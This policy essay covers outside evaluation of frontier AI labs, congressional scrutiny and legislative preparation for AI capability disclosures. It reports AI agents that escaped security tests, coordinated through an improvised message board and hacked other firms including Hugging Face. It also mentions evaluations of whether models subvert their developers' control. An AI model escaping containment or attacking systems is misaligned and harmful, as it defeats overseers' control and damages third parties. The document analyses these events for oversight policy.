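In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic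 cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

METR's earlier reviews suggest that outside checking is worthwhile. METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of that report in which Anthropic was less certain, putting the speed-up just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If no one outside Anthropic had read both versions, the public would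 not have known about this difference.

In November, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence it could not discuss.

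Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote.

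Byrne's committee therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the committee should not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people in AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself had acknowledged the social ties. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, which counts against the suspicion that it would simply approve the company's claims, though it still depends on Anthropic for access.

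OpenAI's programme, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower. Of its four assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce have explained their terms in the most detail:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
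| What OpenAI can keep out of print | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor can still tell the public | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement that sets out Apollo's publication terms. Under these terms, OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo must leave out anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits as an essential condition for Apollo.

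In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings. But its terms ban it from publishing results about internal models. That would be a serious problem for checking a capability disclosure, because developers often find a dangerous ability before they release the model. An assessor bound by these terms could not have published its own results on the models that found the weaknesses in encryption.

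In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it.

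Thorough checking is also expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. An evaluator that has built a large business around one client has an obvious reason to keep that client satisfied.

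Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. This would suit capability disclosures well, but only if the claims are precise enough to test. An evaluator could test whether a model finds unknown flaws in browsers with almost no guidance, but would struggle to test whether the consequences for national security could be severe.

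### Findings, requests and interests

White's letter to Byrne also shows how easily a company can mix evidence with advocacy. After refusing to supply the redacted findings, she mentioned Amodei's principles for AI legislation, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Mythos announcement likewise moved from software flaws to America's lead in AI. Readers who dislike a company's policy proposals may then distrust its findings, as critics did after the espionage disclosure.

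A laboratory could publish its findings first and its policy requests in a separate document a few weeks later. Officials could then accept the evidence and reject the request. The company would lose some influence by waiting, because other advocates would not wait and the policy window might close. Releasing both documents on the same day would achieve little, since reporters would cover them as one story.

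The findings should also include a short statement of interests, covering what the company sells to the people it is warning and which bills it supports. Anthropic's April announcement did say that participants who had used up their free credits for Mythos would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. But the company presented these prices as practical information and did not acknowledge that defenders who followed its advice would become paying customers.

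Declaring an interest can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A declaration is therefore a poor substitute for letting outsiders check the claim.

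### When Congress finds the answers incomplete

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from security tests and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats wrote to both companies asking for more information, including the logs, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI a week later.

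Casar told both companies on 2 September that their answers were insufficient. In the letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) objected that outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access, covering events from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Reports published after OpenAI's first disclosure had also shown that the incident was much larger, with about 1,200 agents coordinating through an improvised message board and some 700 taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

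Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In the letter to Amodei, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which models and what period those runs covered, so outsiders could not tell whether there had been other incidents. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three. Casar wrote that outsiders could not evaluate this claim without the logs.

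These gaps kept the argument on what had happened, when Congress could have been discussing how to contain AI agents during tests. They also allowed the questions to broaden. The September letters criticized both companies for not promising safeguards that would "guarantee no recurrence", which no developer could honestly promise, and for not saying whether they would keep pursuing self-improving AI in the meantime.

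More complete answers would not have prevented all of this, because Casar had linked the security risk to the threat of job losses before either company replied. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) shows that he made this link when he asked the Speaker to hold hearings with AI executives, on the same day as his first letters. Three days earlier, the news site TNW reports, he had introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI.

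The companies may have had good reasons to withhold raw logs, which could reveal attack methods or a victim's data. Those reasons apply much less to a count of how often models had acted outside their permitted systems. For each question, a better reply would give an answer, a reason for withholding it, or a date by which the company expects to know. The most sensitive logs could go to an evaluator who is free to report its findings.

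Laboratories can also set dates for follow-up reports. In April, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing and on the flaws that participants had fixed. Such a report is most useful if it compares the number of flaws found with the number fixed, because legislators can then see whether the delay lies in finding flaws or in fixing them. Corrections belong at the top of the original announcement, since people will keep quoting it. A correction can embarrass a company and may produce another bad headline, but correcting errors promptly gives outsiders less reason to suspect that the company is hiding something.

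### Should a laboratory steer policy at all?

Some people would object to much of this advice because nobody elected these companies. They would say that a laboratory should report what its model can do and leave the remedy to governments. The objection has merit, because a company can narrow a warning to protect itself. The rewritten Mythos warning above includes actions for software makers and users, but not a slowdown by Anthropic. Someone who thinks that nobody should build such models would see that omission as self-serving, and a fair version would also explain why Anthropic chose to continue.

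But publishing only the test results would not be neutral either, because it would leave the interpretation to whoever had a bill ready, and those people have their own interests. Laboratories also know things governments need to know, such as whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped a particular attack. They have no comparable expertise on whether a safeguard is worth the burden it places on the public, or which country should lead in AI.

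A laboratory can help officials judge whether a proposal fits the problem without choosing the policy for them, if it gives the same help with proposals it dislikes. After Seth Magaziner suggested instantly flagging requests to find weaknesses in a network, Anthropic could have published an estimate of how many false alarms this would cause and let Congress decide whether that was too many.

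## What governments and legislatures can prepare

Governments can't choose when a developer will announce a dangerous capability, but they can decide in advance who will check the claim, which proposals to have ready, and how to evaluate whether the response worked. American officials had made few of these decisions by April 2026, which helps explain why they improvised their response to Claude Mythos Preview and again to the bypass in June.

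### What three earlier crises had in place

In March 2026 Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, compared the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 to draw lessons for a future AI crisis. It found that governments in a crisis mostly use institutions they already have.

In 2008, central banks and finance ministries had legal powers, data, and staff who understood how a banking panic spreads. They moved fast, and lasting rules on bank capital followed. WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government then reorganised how it handles such attacks. Little changed internationally,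 because no institution had that job. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements. Chatham House blames a weakened World Health Organization, distrust of experts, and governments that preferred accusing each other.

It concludes that reform is most likely to last when the problem is undeniable, the major powers suffer about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and some institution already covers the field. A disclosure about hacking meets the last two conditions fairly well but the first two poorly, because outsiders often dispute what the model can do and one country's new capability can look like a threat to another.

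Three crises are too few to establish a rule. Chatham House counts a response as successful if it changed governance, but takes no position on what good governance would be, and a well-prepared institution can also act quickly on a bad idea. In the WannaCry case, Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Getting people to install fixes is also a weak step in the response to Mythos.

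### Drafts for named capabilities

Kingdon thought it was too late to write a proposal once a policy window opens, so the obvious preparation is to write it earlier. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm that urges AI safety advocates to do this, gives a good example from cybersecurity. A commission published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned that spies had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds, a widely used program for managing networks. Congress then drew on the recommendations for a 2022 law that makes operators of critical infrastructure report serious hacks. The proposal suited the problem because officials had learned of the SolarWinds hack only when a security company chose to tell them. Congress still took 15 months after the hack became public to pass the law, and the agency in charge missed its October 2025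 deadline for the final rules.

The 2008 bank rescue, which gabsherm also cites, is a less tidy example. Treasury officials had written an emergency plan with several options that April. In October Congress approved $700 billion, mainly so that the Treasury could buy banks' bad mortgage assets. Within two weeks the Treasury was instead buying shares in the banks, another option from the April plan. Having that second option ready was useful. The law's loose wording allowed the switch but also gave officials enormous discretion.

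Preparing for the wrong event is another risk. The official British inquiry into COVID-19 found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. A legislature therefore needs several drafts, each written for a particular capability. These are some possibilities:

| A developer shows that a model can… | Draft to have ready | Objection to settle beforehand |
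|---|---|---|
| Find serious flaws in widely used software | Money for the people who maintain it, and legal protection for companies that report flaws | Whether the protection would shield careless companies |
| Weaken encryption now in use | Earlier deadlines for replacing it | Who pays for equipment that can't run the new algorithms |
| Help a novice make a biological weapon | Compulsory screening of DNA orders under one regulator | How to cover foreign suppliers |
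| Break out of a test and attack other systems | Standards for isolating tests, and a duty to warn victims and keep logs | How much to publish about the method |

The drafts also have to fit the legislature's calendar. A California bill normally takes effect the following January, and an earlier date usually requires a two-thirds vote or another special route (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

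### Which event should trigger which policy

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, separate three moments: when somebody shows that a model has a capability, when people start using it widely, and when it changes society. They argue that security policy should respond to the first, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, with RAND staff directing, checking and revising it.)

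This separation would have helped in August 2026, when Representative Greg Casar linked escaped AI agents to mass unemployment. The escapes were a reason to act on how companies isolate their tests, though they were not evidence about jobs. However, Sarma and colleagues add that unemployment insurance and retraining take years to set up, so Casar could reasonably want Congress to build the programmes now and expand them if jobs disappear.

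They also warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance, and argue about what it means once a model crosses it. Banking offers some support. A 1991 American law requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2011 that this had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. A safer design is a trigger that requires officials to review the evidence and publish a decision by a certain date.

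Another proposal sorts incidents by how they spread. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the tracking of disease and describe six phases for any type of AI harm:

1. Nobody has recorded a case.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases grow faster than use of the technology, with no effective controls.
4. Cases settle at a high level, still without effective controls.
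5. Cases continue, but controls have made them fewer and milder.
6. Cases are rare because the controls work.

A government might only monitor a harm in the second phase, then demand reports and audits in the third. But the phase is hard to identify from poor data. For driverless cars, the researchers found only 75 incidents over more than ten years in a database built from news stories, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. California requires companies to report every collision and the miles they drive, so analysts can calculate a collision rate. The researchers concluded that statistical models of news reports can't identify the phase on their own, and that a panel of experts should judge it with the models' help.

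The phased scheme suits common harms such as fraud with faked voices and videos. It suits capability disclosures less well, because a newly disclosed danger usually starts in the first phase, when the scheme recommends little more than watching. Waiting for a later phase to act would be too late for a biological weapon. For very severe harms, officials should respond to the capability itself, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, and use the phases for other harms.

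### Reports on a timetable

A developer's announcement is a surprise partly because nobody outside the company gets regular information about its models. Reporting laws are meant to change this. One such law, California's SB 53, followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published a draft for comment before their final report in June 2025. In July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 along the lines they recommended. Newsom signed it on 29 September, six weeks before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign.

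According to IAPP, New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, subject to amendments. FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope and core duties of the two laws as now largely identical. KPMG reports that Illinois followed in mid-2026 and added a requirement for yearly independent audits. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and developers of general-purpose models can comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

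| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if they develop or operate the model in New York | Developers of the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
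| Routine documents | A published safety framework, a public report on each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | A published safety framework, a public report on each new model, and registration with the state | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

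These incident reports would have replaced few of the surprise announcements of 2025 and 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's definitions, under which loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten more than fifty people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property. Mythos had hurt nobody when Anthropic announced it, and neither had the encryption weaknesses. Large developers must also publish a report on each new model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks, which comes closer to replacing surprise announcements. But that report is due when the developer deploys the model, and the models that found the encryption weaknesses were unreleased.

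*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One way would be to require reports of near misses, as aviation does. American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent NASA more than two million confidential safety reports since 1976, in return for some protection from penalties.

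Data breach laws offer evidence about compulsory notices. California was the first state to make companies tell customers about a breach, and every other state eventually copied it. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent, a modest benefit from an inexpensive measure. Unlike a report to a state office, a breach notice also tells customers what to do next, such as changing a password.

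California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Companies may be franker as a result, but only officials learn of incidents early, and the public still has to wait for an announcement. California is due to start publishing an anonymised yearly summary in 2027. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

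A Senate draft from September would displace state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the government block model releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would be of little use to officials who don't know what a model can do, so the law would also need to require regular reports.

### Checking the claim quickly

When a disclosure comes as a surprise, someone other than the developer should test its claims before legislators base laws on them. Bank regulators did something similar in 2009, when outsiders could not tell how much the largest American banks stood to lose. Regulators tested 19 of them against the same bad scenario and, after about ten weeks, published the results for each bank. Ten banks together needed roughly $75 billion more capital. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found in 2010 that investors had already worked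 out which banks were short of capital but not by how much, so the published figures gave them new information. The regulators already had a legal right to the banks' records, and the Treasury had money ready for any bank that could not raise its own.

A useful first finding on an AI model could fit on a page. It would cover whether the model did what the developer described, how much skill the user needed, and whether a model already on the market could do the same. The last point mattered most in the June shutdown, and only Anthropic published a comparison. If a government laboratory had run the same tests, its results could have strengthened the case for the shutdown order or prevented it. The secret benchmark in Trump's June order does not fill this gap.

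Staff are the main constraint. The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before those powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*).

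Legal powers also do not guarantee that regulators learn of incidents early. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

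Testers who work quickly may make mistakes, so their first finding should state how confident they are and when they will update it. They should also be able to publish without a minister's approval, because otherwise people will suspect any result that suits the government.

### A written reason for each measure

Legislators could also require every proposal that cites a disclosure to include a short statement of how it would reduce the disclosed danger. The sponsor would list the steps by which the measure would do this, name the most doubtful one, and say when the measure would start to work.

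Similar requirements have a mixed record. Since 2011, every bill in the House of Representatives has needed a statement of the constitutional power behind it, and many sponsors just cite the article that lists Congress's powers. American agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules for much longer, but Hahn and Tetlock concluded in 2008 that the analyses were often poor and that there was little evidence they had improved decisions much. A statement about fit would probably become boilerplate too, unless a committee's own staff or a legislature's research office had to publish a reply.

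In September 2026, after reports of escaped agents, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new AI safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include independent testing at every stage of a model's development, wider incident reporting, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

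A statement for the shutdown power would be roughly that an agent escapes from a test, someone notices and tells the state, the developer fails to stop it, the state orders a shutdown, and the developer is still able to comply. The doubtful steps are that someone notices in time and that the developer needs an order. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Testing how well a company isolates its agents, and requiring it to report escapes promptly, would therefore help sooner. The shutdown power is a reasonable backup. The cap on self-improving AI mainly addresses a different danger, so it needs its own evidence.

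### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Renewal often becomes a habit, even though these clauses seem ideal for laws that legislators pass before they know much. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within about a week. It kept renewing or re-enacting the temporary powers until a permanent law replaced them in 2001. The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave the House of Commons a vote on renewal every six months. Members renewed it by 330 votes to 24, then by 484 to 76, then without a count, although ministers dropped some powers early. Congress likewise made permanent most of the PATRIOT Act powers that had an expiry date.

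Renewal may be the right decision, but a deadline does not make anyone study the evidence, whether the law is renewed or expires. The American ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, and then rejected the whole bill by 90 to 8. The ban lapsed that September. A government-funded evaluation had found that renewing the ban would probably have only a small effect on gun violence, but the outcome depended more on the bill the extension was attached to than on this evidence.

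Useful laws can also lapse by accident. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats expired for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a government shutdown. That law was more relevant to the espionage campaign than anything else discussed at the December 2025 hearing. A bipartisan House draft would extend it to fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

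Sunset laws have worked better in Texas, where a commission with its own staff has reviewed most state agencies since 1977, normally every 12 years. An agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. The reviews have closed around 40 agencies outright and changed many others. Dozens of states passed similar laws in the 1970s and early 1980s, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended them, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Sunset deadlines seem to work best when a particular body has the time and money to prepare for them.

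Twelve years is far too long to wait before reviewing an emergency AI measure. Most would be better suited to a review after one year, by a named body that must report before the legislature votes on renewal. What happens if the legislature does nothing should depend on whether it would be worse to end the measure too early or keep it too long. A restriction on who may use a model should lapse, because officials may otherwise keep it out of caution long after other developers have matched the model's capabilities. Funding for software repairs should continue, because the flaws will still be there.

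The same House draft would override state laws on AI development, but with a sunset after three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). States would then regain their powers unless Congress acted, which gives opponents of state regulation a reason to negotiate a permanent federal law.

### Investigating without assigning blame

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every American civil air crash. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, and courts may not use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts but take no part in the analysis. The Transportation Department must answer each recommendation within 90 days. By the board's own count, the organisations it addresses have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. Flying has also become much safer,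 though much of the improvement is due to better engines and training.

Even a good investigation can't ensure that Congress follows its findings. In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had reacted wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall. The next year Congress passed a law that requires most new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, though the board had not recommended such a rule and both pilots of the crashed plane had more hours than that. The law also improved training for stalls, which closely fit the accident. Because the board's findings were public, people could at least check which measures addressed what had gone wrong.

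President Biden created a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order. In 2024 it published a severe report on how hackers got into government email through Microsoft, but it had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An AI board would need a statute that establishes it and guarantees its access to evidence, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on the access OpenAI gave them.

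Air-crash reports often take a year or more, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model under investigation. International aviation rules also call for a preliminary report within 30 days, which is a better pattern for AI. The rules cover serious near misses as well as crashes, so a similar board for AI could examine cases where an agent escaped but injured nobody. In a case like Mythos, where nothing went wrong with the model, the government's response may deserve investigation more than the model does. An independent account of why Commerce imposed its June controls would answer questions that Congress was still asking in July.

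### Preparation or opportunism

All this advice helps people who want to use a crisis, whatever their cause. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around", and that his job was to keep good ones available. Naomi Klein described much the same method in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), arguing that his followers had used disasters to push through free-market policies that voters would otherwise have refused.

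gabsherm wants advocates of AI safety to adopt it, with short proposals, trusted contacts among congressional staff, and definitions of the problem in circulation before the event. The strongest argument for this is that others will be ready anyway. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. If people worried about AI wait politely until after a disaster to start drafting, somebody else's draft will pass. They also argue that AI may advance too quickly for a long campaign to recover from a lost opportunity.

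But their proposals may still not fit the event that opens the policy window. Some advocates regretted that Mythos had made officials worry about hacking, and hoped to redirect attention to the possibility of humans losing control of AI. That concern may be more important, but it was not what Anthropic had disclosed. Rules on loss of control are about as far removed from Mythos as the chip exports that David Feith connected to it. The agents that escaped in July were a much closer match for these advocates' concern.

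Preparation differs from opportunism mainly in whether the proposed policy addresses the danger that was disclosed, and advocates can commit to that test in advance. A group that wants licences for frontier models could publish a list of the capabilities that would justify them, explain how a licence would reduce each danger, and name some alarming events that would not count as grounds for licensing. The group would then find it hard to cite every alarming news story as support.

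Publishing the draft is a second safeguard. The cybersecurity commission's recommendations were public for nine months before the SolarWinds news. The Treasury's plan for the banks had not been published in advance, and most members of Congress had about two weeks to consider spending $700 billion. Some material, such as details of an unrepaired flaw, has to stay secret, but the legal power officials want over it rarely needs to be.

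Criticism is useful only if a proposal's backers change the proposal or answer the critics. In 2001, the backers of delayed-notice searches did neither. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener accepted a narrower bill based on experts' advice and gave up the shutdown requirement. Newsom's own advisers have now brought that requirement back in a stronger form. Their version should get the same scrutiny as the original, and they should answer the objections Newsom raised in his veto.
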